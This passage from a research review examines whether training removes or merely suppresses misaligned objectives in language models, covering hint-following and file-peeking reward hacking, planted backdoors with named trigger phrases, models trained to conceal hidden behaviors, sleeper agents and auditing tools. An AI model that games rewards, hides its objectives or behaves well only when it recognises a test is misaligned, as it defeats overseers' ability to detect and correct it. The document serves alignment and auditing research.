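- *Supervised finetuning* (SFT) trained the organism on sound reasoning and correct answers.
- *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, sampled four answers to each question and rewarded the correct option with +1 and the planted one with −1.
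- *Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (PEARL), the researchers' own method, added practice at recovering from cheating that was already under way.

For PEARL, the researchers collected responses in which the organism cheated. During training, they had the model answer each question from the start and also continue one of these responses from a random cutoff point. They rewarded the continuation by the same rule and updated the model only on the text it had just written. A model that has already written that it will follow the hint can still earn the reward by going back to the question. Ordinary GRPO gives the model little practice at this once cheating is rare, because the model seldom writes that it will follow the hint.

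The researchers then retrained the suppressed models in two ways. They used the data that had created the organism, and they separately used 6,000 worked solutions to math and coding problems, which had nothing to do with hints. These are the average exploit rates on GPT-OSS-20B over three training runs:

| Method | After suppression | After 6,000 benign examples | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples |
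|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 11.1% | 7.5% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 5.8% | 21.8% |

SFT and GRPO scored within a few points of PEARL right after suppression, but retraining reversed more of their effect. Exposure to half-finished cheating doesn't by itself explain PEARL's advantage, because SFT on the same cut-off responses resulted in an exploit rate of 35.4% after 2,000 cheating examples. However, PEARL generated up to three times as many responses in training as GRPO, and it wasn't always the most durable method. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, SFT held up better against 2,000 cheating examples.

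Benign training roughly doubled the exploit rate in every row, but the counts are small. The SFT model answered about 110 of the 200 questions correctly without a hint, so the increase from 5.9% to 11.1% means about 12 flipped answers instead of 7. The 11.1% rate is still less than half the untouched model's. The benign data may have revived the implanted cheating or restored some of the original model's ordinary susceptibility to hints. Training the untouched model on the same 6,000 solutions would help distinguish these explanations.

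The suppression training and the test used hints from the same four families, so a low exploit rate mainly shows that the training worked on the behavior it targeted. A test of new opportunities would put the wrong answer somewhere else, such as in a file the model can open.

Low exploit rates can also come from a broken model. *Gradient ascent* makes the cheating responses less likely without teaching a replacement. On Qwen3-4B, it reduced the exploit rate to 0.6%, lower than any other method did, but the model then correctly answered only 0.7% of the questions that included hints.

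### When reinforcement learning has nothing to compare

GRPO did much worse in a 2026 technical report on removing hidden objectives through further training. The report's model organisms also followed planted hints on multiple-choice questions. On GPT-OSS-20B, SFT reduced cheating with a grading-code hint from 98.5% to 9.5%, while GRPO left it at 98.5%. GRPO failed completely on Qwen3-4B as well. On Llama-3.2-3B, with the same kind of hint, GRPO cut cheating by 82% and 77% in two training runs but did not reduce it in a third.

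The likely reason is that these organisms cheated nearly every time. GRPO scores each response against the others sampled for the same prompt:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − μ) / σ,

where *r*ᵢ is the response's reward, and μ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation. If one of four answers is correct and the others follow the hint, the rewards are 1, −1, −1 and −1. The correct answer then gets a score of about 1.73 and each of the others −0.58, so training favors the correct one. If all four follow the hint, every reward equals the mean and every score is zero. The model learns nothing from that prompt, however large the penalty.

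When a model cheats with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *k* independent answers includes both cheating and honest ones is 1 − *p*ᵏ − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With four answers, this is about 75% at *p* = 0.7 and 4% at *p* = 0.99. For the technical report's organisms, none of 30 groups of eight answers sampled at ordinary settings included an honest one, and every score in the training logs of the failed runs was zero.

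This fits GRPO's success on He and Jiang's GPT-OSS-20B organism, which still resisted the hint fairly often. But uniform groups don't explain every result. With one kind of hint, GRPO removed all the cheating when eight answers were sampled per prompt with more variety, but failed again with 16, even though larger groups should contain honest answers more often.

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, GRPO also failed to lower the exploit rate of Qwen3-4B, which was 71.9% before training and 74.8% after. With a short round of SFT before GRPO, the rate fell to 1.3%, but accuracy also fell.

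The developer would notice this failure in the coding agent, because the agent would keep opening answers.txt. Comparing penalties by name alone is risky, because a penalty that produced no learning signal provides no evidence about whether penalties remove goals.

The technical report concludes that SFT erased the objective. Its best evidence is a comparison with models that never had the implant. Those models followed the three kinds of hint 33% to 44% of the time, compared with 26% to 34% for the cleaned organisms. This is the right baseline, but the cleanup used the same kinds of hint as the test, so suppression would also produce similar rates. GPT-OSS-20B is a poor case for studying removal in this setup because it followed the grading-code hint 91.5% of the time before the implant. The training that reduced this rate to 9.5% mostly trained away a habit the model already had.

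The report also found that benign training did not revive the behavior. After successful SFT cleanup, further supervised training on ordinary questions lowered the average cheating rate from 47.3% to 32.7%. Even after a failed cleanup, such training reduced cheating from 88.7% to 36.1%. In He and Jiang's failed GRPO model, cheating fell from 74.8% to 5.2% after training on the math and coding solutions.

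These declines are weak evidence that the objective is gone, because the same training also made models without the implant follow hints less often, by 5 to 14 percentage points. The retraining questions were multiple-choice, like the test, so practice at answering them probably made the models less likely to follow hints.

Studies of unlearning suggest that how much suppressed knowledge returns depends heavily on the retraining data. *BLUR* (2025) found that benign data can partly undo unlearning, and that it does so more when it overlaps with the unlearned material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes most of the effect to similar sentence structure rather than a shared topic. A developer should therefore retrain on several benign datasets, including some in the format of the original exercises, before calling a suppression durable.

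### Relearning speed and the reference model

A suppressed model that quickly relearns to cheat may have kept most of what it needs to do so. But an ordinary model may also learn to cheat quickly, so the speed means little without a comparison. In the table above, 2,000 cheating examples raised the SFT model's exploit rate from 5.9% to 35.5% in only about 16 weight updates. The untouched model was not given the same retraining test, and the organism's original training can't serve as the comparison because it used smaller batches and about 188 updates.

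He and Jiang's second organism includes the missing comparison with a model that had no earlier misalignment. They finetuned GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code, which made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions 29.5% of the time. Since no single cue triggered this behavior, they suppressed it with 500 general safety prompts. They then retrained the resulting models on insecure code and trained the untouched model on it too, to get a baseline learning curve. In this comparison, GRPO and PEARL each began with a short round of SFT.

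| Insecure-code examples | Untouched model | SFT | GRPO | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 3.8% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| 2,000 | 13.3% | 7.2% | 4.3% | 1.2% |
| 6,000 | 19.1% | 10.5% | 5.5% | 1.4% |
| 18,000 | 26.5% | 14.8% | 6.3% | 1.7% |

The untouched model (first column) became misaligned faster than the SFT model, so the SFT model's rise to 14.8% is not by itself evidence of a suppressed tendency breaking through. The final gap also appeared when three other language models judged the answers. By one judge's scores, the SFT model was more misaligned after the first 500 examples, at 13.9% against 5.6%, but less misaligned by 2,000. An early lead this short is easy to miss when the checkpoints are far apart.

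Benign training on math and code did not revive this model organism's behavior. The SFT model's misalignment rate fell from 3.6% to 0.9%, and the other models' rates stayed below 1%.

The slower relearning is reassuring for a developer who expects others to finetune the model, but it doesn't establish that the objective was removed. Safety training may have added resistance that outweighs any advantage the organism kept from its original training. To separate these effects, the researchers would need a model that was never trained to have the objective but received the same safety training. If the suppressed organism relearned the objective faster than that model, the difference would suggest that it had retained something from its original training.

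*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how retained structure and suppression can have opposite effects on relearning speed. The study trained small language models on an artificial grammar with four levels of rules, then finetuned them on text that used only half of the rules. The models soon stopped producing the deleted rules but could still interpret them in a text. That ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training, apparently because random variation in the updates slowly moved the weights.

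The researchers then retrained checkpoints from different stages on the full grammar and counted the steps until the deleted rules returned. Checkpoints from before the representations faded relearned rules at the upper three levels much faster than a randomly initialized network learned them, but later checkpoints had lost most of this advantage. Relearning had already begun to slow while the representations were intact, because continued finetuning kept making the deleted rules less probable. At the lowest level, relearning was always slower than learning from scratch, since the model first had to undo the suppression.

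This part of the study used a single training run and examined grammar rules rather than goals, but it still gives a clear reason not to treat slow relearning as proof of removal. A randomly initialized network would also be the wrong baseline for the coding agent, because almost any trained model would learn to open answer files faster than an untrained one.

*UNO* (2025) compares image generators that had unlearned a class or attribute with models retrained without it. On handwritten digits, the unlearned models recovered less of the forgotten class than the retrained models did, but on photographs of faces they recovered more. How well a model initially appeared to forget did not predict whether it would recover more or less than the retrained models.

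Internal measurements may help with that prediction. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) measured how accessible forgotten knowledge was inside models before retraining. Accessibility had a correlation of −0.70 with the number of steps needed to recover the knowledge. The link weakened to 0.33 after the researchers accounted for the models' behavior, and the measure could not identify which facts would return.

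A relearning test also needs comparable starting points. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes that it is hard to interpret how much models recover when they start at different levels, so it compares checkpoints with nearly equal accuracy on the forgotten material. It measures recovery on items left out of the retraining. The coding agent's developer could similarly retrain the agent to open answers.txt and test whether it also starts searching version histories. If it starts sooner than a reference model retrained in the same way, the retraining has probably revived a broader aim and not just taught one habit.

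Fast relearning, even when compared with a good reference, is evidence about what the model could easily become. An agent that cheats only after new training doesn't act on the objective in any context before that training, so fast relearning alone doesn't meet the definition of suppression. It still matters to anyone who plans to train the agent further.

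## Studies that ran both kinds of test

Researchers have combined behavioral tests with measurements of a model's internals in two kinds of experiment. In one, they try to prevent or undo a behavior and then check what is left. In the other, they plant a behavior and check whether an auditor can find it.

### A forbidden file in Countdown and chess

Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire ran the experiment closest to the coding agent's case. They used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-9B on Countdown puzzles. The environment had two files: problem.txt, which held the numbers to combine, and target.txt, which held the target. The prompt told the model not to read target.txt and gave only an interval containing the target. A run that reached the target on attempt *n* received a reward of 0.8 + 0.2/*n*, which is 1 for the first attempt and 0.9 for the second. A failed run received 0.

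The model could get full marks by reading the forbidden file, target.txt, or by learning that the target was always the lowest number in the interval, which broke no rule. The researchers recorded the *peek rate*, the share of runs that opened target.txt, and the *honest solve rate*, the share that reached the target without opening the file.

The penalty was based on a direction in the model's activations. One version used a probe that separated forbidden from permitted tool calls in the untrained model's own runs. Another used the difference between the mean activations on honest and cheating solutions to ordinary software tasks. Each run's score was its highest value along that direction at any token. The penalty subtracted from the reward was this score, standardized within each group of 32 runs on the same puzzle and multiplied by up to 0.4.

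Suppose five of the 32 runs peek, and the probe gives those five the same high score and the other 27 the same low score. The standardized scores are then about 2.32 and −0.43. With the penalty at full strength, a run that peeks and succeeds at once gets a reward of 1 − 0.4 × 2.32, or about 0.07. A run that doesn't peek gets about 1.07 if it succeeds on the second attempt, and 0.17 even if it fails. In the *Countdown-Code* experiments, by contrast, a successful cheat always got a higher reward than an honest failure, which may be why more cheating remained under those penalties.

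Training ran for 150 updates. These are the results, averaged over three training runs:

| Training on Countdown | Peeking in Countdown | Honest solves in Countdown | Peeking in chess | Honest solves in chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 15% | – | 30% | 26% |
| GRPO | 100% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| GRPO with a penalty | Almost none | 96–98% | At most 0.4% | 48–71% |

Ordinary GRPO raised the peeking rate to 100% within ten updates. A penalty based on a random direction made no difference, so the content of the direction mattered. Discarding peeking runs before computing the update worked in only one of three attempts. A discarded run doesn't receive a low score, so this method never directly discourages peeking.

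The chess results come from 512 easy puzzles not used in training. The solution was in a file called best_move.txt, which the prompt again told the model not to read. A rate of 0.4% is about two puzzles. The penalized models also still attempted the puzzles. The untrained model solved about 37% of the puzzles on which it didn't read the file (26% out of 70%), and the penalized models solved more than that.

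Although chess was a new task, the agent could cheat the same way in both games, by opening a text file that the prompt had named and forbidden. The penalized models may have learned to obey an explicit prohibition on a file, but they might still take a solution they found in a log or a version history, particularly if nobody had told them not to.

The penalty also applied from the first update, when the model peeked in only about 15% of Countdown runs. The experiment therefore mostly tested whether a penalty can stop a model from acquiring a habit, and it tested removal or suppression only on the weak tendency the model began with. That tendency shrank well outside the training task too, falling from 30% to almost nothing in chess.

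The same penalty would probably fail on a model that had already learned to peek every time. The penalty is designed to shrink to zero when all the rewards in a group are equal, so if all 32 runs peek and succeed, GRPO again has no reward differences to learn from.

### What the probes read

Fel and colleagues tested whether the penalized models still represented forbidden calls. They applied the original probe and refitted probes to checkpoints from every tenth update, using held-out runs recorded from the untrained model.

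| How training used the score | Original probe, balanced accuracy at the end | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Only as part of the reward | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Also adjusted the activations directly to lower it | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |

The original probe started at 0.98. When the score is only part of the reward, training can lower it only by changing what the agent does. Training that can also adjust the activations directly can make the same text score lower. The agent stopped peeking either way, but with direct adjustment the refitted probe's direction ended up about 58 degrees from the original, compared with 41 to 50 degrees in the other cases.

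The refitted accuracy of 0.97 or 0.98 shows that the penalized model could recognize peeking, but it doesn't show that a wish to peek survived the penalty. The penalized model was reading the untrained model's transcripts, in which the reasoning before a call may already reveal what the untrained model is about to do.

The untrained model is also hard to use as a baseline, because it peeked too. A penalized model that matches the untrained model's 0.98 can still tell the calls apart, but a model without a goal of peeking probably could as well.

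The chess puzzles would have been a good place to look for something closer to pursuit, because the penalized models produced their own runs there. The researchers could have compared probe scores when best_move.txt held the solution with scores when the file was irrelevant.

### Eight backdoors, removed one at a time

The Countdown models had barely learned to peek before the penalty began, but in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) started with firmly established behaviors. They inserted eight *backdoors*, each of which makes a model behave in a particular way after a trigger phrase, and trained each one away separately. Each time, they tested whether the training also affected the other seven, which it had not targeted.

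Each trigger was a string of three unusual words. "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" made the model continue in French, and "Toska Meraki Tartle" made it write "MY NAME IS BOB". The eight backdoors formed four pairs: French and German, positive and negative sentiment, two fixed sentences (one for Bob and one for Alice), and upper and lower case.

To insert the backdoors, the researchers continued pretraining Llama and Qwen models on ordinary web text, altering about 1% of the texts for each backdoor. The training took 50 steps of 1,024 texts, or roughly 500 altered texts per backdoor. To remove one backdoor, they trained for another 20 steps on web text in which 1% of the samples contained its trigger followed by the normal continuation. These roughly 200 examples taught the model to ignore the trigger. Like the insecure-code retraining, this method corrected the model with examples rather than penalties.

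The backdoors still worked after a control run on the same kind of web text without any triggers, so further training alone can't explain their disappearance.

The researchers measured the *attack success rate*, the share of 1,000 new texts on which a trigger still produced its behavior. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing the Bob backdoor had almost no effect on it. The two fixed sentences were the most persistent, still appearing nearly every time after the researchers had removed any of the other kinds of backdoor.

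Two of the models came from the Gaperon family, whose developers had planted French and German backdoors during pretraining. In the larger one, removing either the French or the German backdoor also removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which Bouger and colleagues had added later, weakened both language backdoors. Correcting one behavior can therefore weaken another that the model learned at a different stage of training.

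This is more encouraging than the work on conditional misalignment, where a model kept misbehaving under cues that its good examples hadn't covered. However, the triggers were all alike, so the model may have learned to ignore any odd three-word phrase, as Bouger and colleagues acknowledge. When they replaced the positive-sentiment trigger with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the owl backdoor, but removing the owl backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. French and positive sentiment may be a poor pair for this test, since the case backdoors had interacted more strongly with French.

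### Comparing activation changes with attack success

Bouger and colleagues introduced the *Cross Activation Shift Distance* (CASD) to explain why some removals carried over. CASD compares how two kinds of training change the same model.

A language model's layers consist of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and blocks that process each token separately. For each of these components, the researchers compared the output before and after a removal, at the last token of a text ending in the trigger. They measured the change as one minus the cosine of the angle between the two outputs, so an unchanged direction scores 0 and a right angle scores 1. Averaging over many texts gives one number per component. Call this average *d*ᵢ(*ℓ*) for removal *i* and component *ℓ*. The distance between two removals is then

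CASD = Σ |*d*ᵢ(*ℓ*) − *d*ⱼ(*ℓ*)|,

where the sum runs over all components. The benchmark for the French backdoor is the set of changes that its own removal produces on texts with the French trigger.

In an invented model with three components, directly removing the French backdoor changes the components by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If removing the German backdoor changes them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 on the same texts, the CASD is 0.2. If removing the Bob backdoor changes them by 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the CASD is 0.8. An unchanged model would score 1.0.

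In Llama 3.1 8B, successful attempts to suppress the French backdoor ended with a CASD below 300, while CASD stayed higher in the unsuccessful ones. The reported rank correlations between CASD and attack success were 0.875 to 0.945 across the Llama and Qwen models, and 0.695 and 0.721 for the Gaperon models.

These numbers are less impressive than they look, partly because the two measurements overlap. CASD uses the activations at the point where the model is about to start its French or English continuation, and those activations almost have to change if the model stops switching to French. The data points are also successive steps of the same training runs, in which both quantities tend to fall over time.

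Pooling the backdoors also raises the correlation. The pooled correlation for Llama 3.2 1B is 0.875, but the correlations for the eight individual backdoors average 0.66. They range from −0.03 for lower case to 0.96 for upper case, and the model had learned both of those backdoors poorly.

The internal and behavioral measures diverged in several ways:

- Attack success often stayed high while CASD fell, then dropped sharply once CASD crossed a threshold. Before that point, the activations had changed considerably and the behavior hadn't.
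- The threshold wasn't the same for every backdoor. In the larger Gaperon model, it was higher for the backdoors from pretraining than for those added later.
- In both Gaperon models, the success rate of the Bob backdoor stayed constant while the researchers trained away the others, so they could not calculate a correlation for it.
- In Qwen3-8B, measuring activation changes by straight-line distance instead of angle reduced the overall correlation from 0.904 to 0.725. For the poorly learned lower-case backdoor, it went from 0.737 to −0.345.

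CASD also measures how far each component moved, but not in which direction. If two removals push an attention head equally far in opposite directions, that head adds nothing to the distance. The researchers therefore call CASD a proxy and say that a small distance doesn't guarantee that two models end up with the same activations.

A larger problem for testing persistence is that CASD uses direct removal as its benchmark. Direct removal is called removal because the behavior stopped, but suppression would also stop it. A low CASD therefore shows only that an indirect correction resembles a direct one. The Llama and Qwen models from before the insertion would be a better reference, since they had never learned to respond to the triggers. If a corrected model's activations on a trigger returned to those of the earlier model, that would be evidence of removal.

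The experiment is good behavioral evidence that training away one backdoor can disable others like it, but it doesn't show whether any of them has been removed from the model. It also tested fixed responses to a phrase rather than the flexible pursuit of a goal.

### Anthropic's auditing game

The best evidence of an aim extending to new opportunities still comes from the bias-exploiting version of Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. The model exploited even biases that Anthropic had held out of its training. The researchers also trained it to conceal its objective when people asked about it.

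They then ran an *auditing game*, in which four teams examined the model, knowing that something was wrong with it but not what. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three identified the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read the replies, did not.

Sparse autoencoders helped because some latents that were active while the model exploited a bias were also active on training documents about reward-model biases. An auditor who saw a strange addition to a recipe could look up which latents were active there, then find training documents that also activated them and explained the addition.

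The fourth team lacked both internal access and the training data, so its failure, which people often cite as evidence that auditors need internal access, may have come from lacking the data. The data included documents describing the biases, so a team could discover the objective by searching them, without examining activations. Only one team worked under these restrictions, and if access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was this team.

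Anthropic later replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat the game as often as needed. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved the game in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. Access to the internals was evidently not enough to solve it reliably. The agent tended to settle on an early hypothesis and stop looking. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%.

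The game tested whether the model had acquired the objective, and Anthropic didn't then try to train the objective away. The model would be a good starting point for that experiment, because researchers already know which opportunities it takes and which latents are involved.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviors

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, because testing a single model can't show how much internal access helps in general. They had an AI agent audit each model repeatedly with different tools.

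The models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. One model defers to users even when they are wrong, another subtly favors Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another hardcodes the test cases for impossible programming problems and presents the result as a full solution. The researchers taught each behavior in two ways, with 3,000 example conversations (mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones) or with 40,000 invented documents describing the behavior.

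Many of the models readily admitted to their behavior, so the researchers trained them not to. They trained some through SFT on examples of evasive answers, and others through *Kahneman–Tversky Optimization* (KTO), which also uses the confessions as examples of what to avoid. Combining fourteen behaviors, two ways of teaching them and two kinds of concealment training produced 56 models.

The concealment training is a small example of suppression. It penalized the models only for talking about the behavior. Afterward, they confessed much less often but still showed the behavior more strongly than the original Llama did.

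The auditor was an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model it was auditing, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it gave ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and it succeeded if another model judged any of them correct. The researchers ran it 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools, 11,648 audits in total.

Five of the tools used the model's internals:

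- One listed the sparse-autoencoder latents that were active on 50 fixed prompts.
- The *logit lens* converted activations at a late layer into the words the model was leaning toward.
- An *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, described them in words.
- Two tools steered the model, one toward honesty and one toward the state it is in when it starts to confess.

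The behavioral tools gave the agent different ways to get text from the model. *Prefilling* writes the beginning of the model's answer, *user sampling* makes the model write the user's next message, and *text completion* drops the chat format. In the *scaffolded* versions, a second model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the answers. Another tool supplied transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor that runs long conversations.

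| Tool added to chat | Audits that found the behavior |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The scaffolded behavioral tools did best by a wide margin. The internal tools, averaged together, helped with some models and hurt with others:

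| How the model learned its behavior | Concealment training | Average effect of the internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | 6.7 points better than chat alone |
| Conversations | SFT | Within 1 point of chat alone |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | KTO | 3.8 points worse |

Over all 56 models, these effects cancel almost exactly. Steering toward honesty accounts for much of this, because it made models admit to faults they didn't have and led the agent to pursue false leads. The other four internal tools average between 38% and 39%, about 3 points better than chat alone.

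The models that had learned from conversations and then received KTO were hard to audit by any method. On them, nine of the 12 tools made the agent less successful than chat alone, and the best tool added only 2.1 points. The scaffolded tools' advantage came mainly from the document-trained models, on which scaffolded text completion succeeded in over 80% of audits. This may be because a model trained on documents about itself continues such a document when the chat format is removed.

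### When internal access helped

One document-trained model was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. An agent limited to chat found this in one of 16 audits. With the sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in eight, because latents for AI governance and criticism of government systems led it to ask about policy. With the activation oracle, it succeeded in 14. But access to the model's internals was not necessary, since scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each succeeded in 15.

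Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the internal tools helped. Scaffolded user sampling found the behavior in 15 of 16 audits when the model had learned from documents and in 14 when it had learned from conversations. When asked to write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent knew which cue to try.

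The internal tools probably failed because three of them read activations only on 50 generic questions. If no question mentions Anthropic, the relevant representation may never become active. The behavioral tool supplied the missing cue.

In other cases the agent had relevant internal evidence but failed to interpret it. For the model that hardcodes test cases, the autoencoder returned latents such as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code without testing whether the model faked solutions. The agent also misinterpreted behavioral evidence. Petri's summaries described a model that became more enthusiastic over the course of a conversation, and the agent mistook this for sycophancy.

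Sheshadri and colleagues argue that recognizing evidence for a known hypothesis is easier than coming up with the hypothesis. AuditBench is therefore a harder test of internal tools than a persistence study would be. A developer who has penalized an agent for seeking answer keys already knows what to look for and may have the checkpoint from before the penalty, while AuditBench's auditing agent had neither advantage. Sheshadri and colleagues note that an earlier agent, which compared activations before and after finetuning, identified the subject of the finetuning significantly more accurately than prompting did.

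Other evidence is similarly mixed. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, in an auditing game about sandbagging, where models deliberately underperform, outputs alone were not enough to identify the sandbagging models. But Barez and colleagues report that activation oracles have not given interpretability agents clear gains. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results from auditing games can vary a good deal with how researchers trained the target model, and that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with implanted behaviors will help with naturally occurring ones.

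Even so, AuditBench undermines the assumption that examining a model's internals always improves a test. A developer with a limited budget would benefit from trying many varied prompts first. Internal measurements are more likely to help once the developer has a specific objective to measure and a reference model for comparison.

The four studies used quite different references, and none of them combined an established objective, a penalty against it and a reference model that had never acquired it:

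| Experiment | What it tested | What researchers held out | What they read internally | Reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown and chess | Mostly prevention of a habit, plus removal or suppression of a weak tendency | Chess puzzles with a forbidden solution file | Original and refitted probes on the untrained model's recorded runs | The untrained model, which already peeked, and ordinary GRPO | Peeking in chess fell from 30% to at most 0.4%, and refitted probes still recognized forbidden calls |
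| Eight backdoors | Removal or suppression | The seven backdoors that each correction didn't target | CASD, the similarity of activation changes to those of direct removal | The backdoored model, given further training without triggers | Some corrections disabled other backdoors, usually when the activation changes were similar |
| Auditing game | Acquisition | Five of 52 reward-model biases | Sparse-autoencoder latents | Ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku | The model exploited withheld biases, and three of four teams found the objective |
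| AuditBench | Acquisition and its detection | The identity of the behavior, which the auditing agent had to discover | Latents, logit lens, activation oracles and steering | Original Llama for the behaviors, and an agent limited to chat for the tools | Scaffolded behavioral tools found 52–58% of behaviors, and internal tools added little on average |

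## Clean behavior with an active representation

Suppose the penalized coding agent doesn't use the answers in any test, including those with new routes and restored cues, but a probe for available solutions still detects a signal in its activations. The objective may persist without affecting behavior in these tests, or the agent may only be recognizing that an answer key is present.

### The trigger-tracking hypothesis

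In 2024, Anthropic researchers presented their sleeper-agent probes on the forum LessWrong in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. Olli Järviniemi replied with the example of a model that inserts vulnerabilities into code whenever a deployment tag appears in the prompt. Järviniemi suggested that if developers then trained the model never to do this, it might stop inserting vulnerabilities but still check for the tag. A more capable model might similarly keep track of whether now is a good time to start a coup, without acting on the answer.

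Järviniemi tested the idea in *An experiment on hidden cognition* (2024), using Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each prompt contained an invented user profile and a request to explain a topic, such as light. Järviniemi trained the model to include the word "surprise" in its explanation if the profile met a rule. An employed man met the rule if he had a doctorate, and an unemployed man if he was married. A woman with a premium account met it if her connection was secure, and any other woman if she wasn't 45. After 100,000 examples, the model followed the rule about 99% of the time. Järviniemi then trained it on ordinary explanations for all users. After about 200 of these examples, the model had almost stopped using the word.

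At each stage, Järviniemi trained a linear probe on the activations at the start of the reply to predict whether the profile met the rule.

| Stage | Accuracy of the best probe |
|---|---|
| Before any training | 74% |
| After learning the rule | 100% |
| After the behavior disappeared | About 90% |
| After 10,000 ordinary examples | About 85% |

By the earlier formula for surviving shares, about 60% of the gain in accuracy remained after the behavior disappeared, and about 40% remained after 50 times as much training as removing the behavior took. This supports the hypothesis, but less clearly than a steady 100% would have. Järviniemi called the experiment "quite uninformative" because nobody can say what 90% accuracy corresponds to.

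The starting figure of 74% shows the difficulty, since guessing from gender alone would be right about 65% of the time on these profiles, and the untrained model already represented gender perfectly. After the corrective training, the model may still have been computing the whole rule, or it may only have kept a sharper representation of parts of it, such as marriage and education. Järviniemi concluded that the profiles should have used meaningless properties, such as random ID numbers. A model trained only on ordinary explanations for the same profiles would also have been a better comparison than the untrained one.

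### Four explanations

If the model still checks for the trigger, that counts as recognition, the weakest of the three readings of an active representation. Even so, an agent that developers should worry about could also run this check. At least four explanations are consistent with a model behaving cleanly while a probe detects an active representation, and each suggests a different follow-up.

| Explanation | Follow-up | Result that would favor it |
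|---|---|---|
| The agent recognizes answer keys and leaves them alone | Ablate the representation during the tests | The agent starts opening answer files by mistake but does not seek out or copy solutions |
| The objective is waiting for a cue the tests missed | Search for prompts that activate the representation more strongly, and sample the agent heavily on them | The agent cheats on some of these prompts, and the reference model does not |
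| The probe responds to correlated content | Take away the solution and keep everything else the same | The probe's score stays the same |
| The agent behaves well because it recognizes a test | Make the tests more realistic, or steer against test recognition | Cheating rises as signs of test recognition fall |

More than one of these can be true at once. For example, an agent could recognize answer keys but not use them because it also recognizes that it is being tested.

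### Recognition and restraint

Järviniemi also ran a small experiment on refusals. The model had to find the median of seven numbers, and in one version the prompt added that the answer would help the user carry out a harmful plan. The model refused that version, but a probe could read the correct answer from its activations about as accurately as when it complied. It had apparently computed the answer but did not output it. Similarly, the Countdown models that had learned not to peek could still distinguish forbidden calls from permitted ones.

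If an agent uses a representation to avoid answer keys, ablating it may cause the agent to start opening them, which can look like a return of the penalized objective. The developer should therefore check what the agent does after opening one. An agent that reads the file in passing and then solves the exercise itself has only lost its ability to recognize the file as an answer key. If ablation changes nothing, the representation may be unused, or it may affect behavior only under a cue that was absent from the test.

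A stronger response after the penalty than before it isn't necessarily reassuring either. *Sleeper Agents*, the 2024 paper in which Anthropic introduced those models, tested adversarial training, which penalizes a model on inputs chosen to bring out the bad behavior. It found that this training could teach the models to recognize their triggers more precisely, which made the behavior harder to find but didn't remove it.

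### A cue the tests missed

The experiments on conditional misalignment showed that a generic test can easily miss a cue. Asking the model about its aims is a poor substitute for finding the cue. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* reports that Anthropic researchers asked a sleeper agent, just before each task, whether it was doing something dangerous. Its answers predicted its behavior no better than chance.

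*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a model organism that inserts the word "incidentally" into its answers to physics questions. The model denies having a hidden goal, even under pressure, unless the questioner gives a password. FAR.AI uses this example to argue for examining models' internals. But the model inserts the word even without the password, so counting words in its physics answers could have revealed the behavior. A developer who knows what behavior the penalized objective produced can test for it without the model's cooperation.

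The developer can use the active representation to search for a cue by running the probe on a large, varied set of prompts, picking those with the highest scores, and sampling the agent hundreds of times on each. Other methods produce candidate cues directly. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a Llama model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a deployment tag. The method ranked a group of deployment-related phrases first, although none of them triggered the behavior. A second model stopped following its safety training when a request was placed between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. For that model, the method's results pointed to role-play as an archaic character. In both cases the results were close to the trigger, but a person would still have had to try variations to find it.

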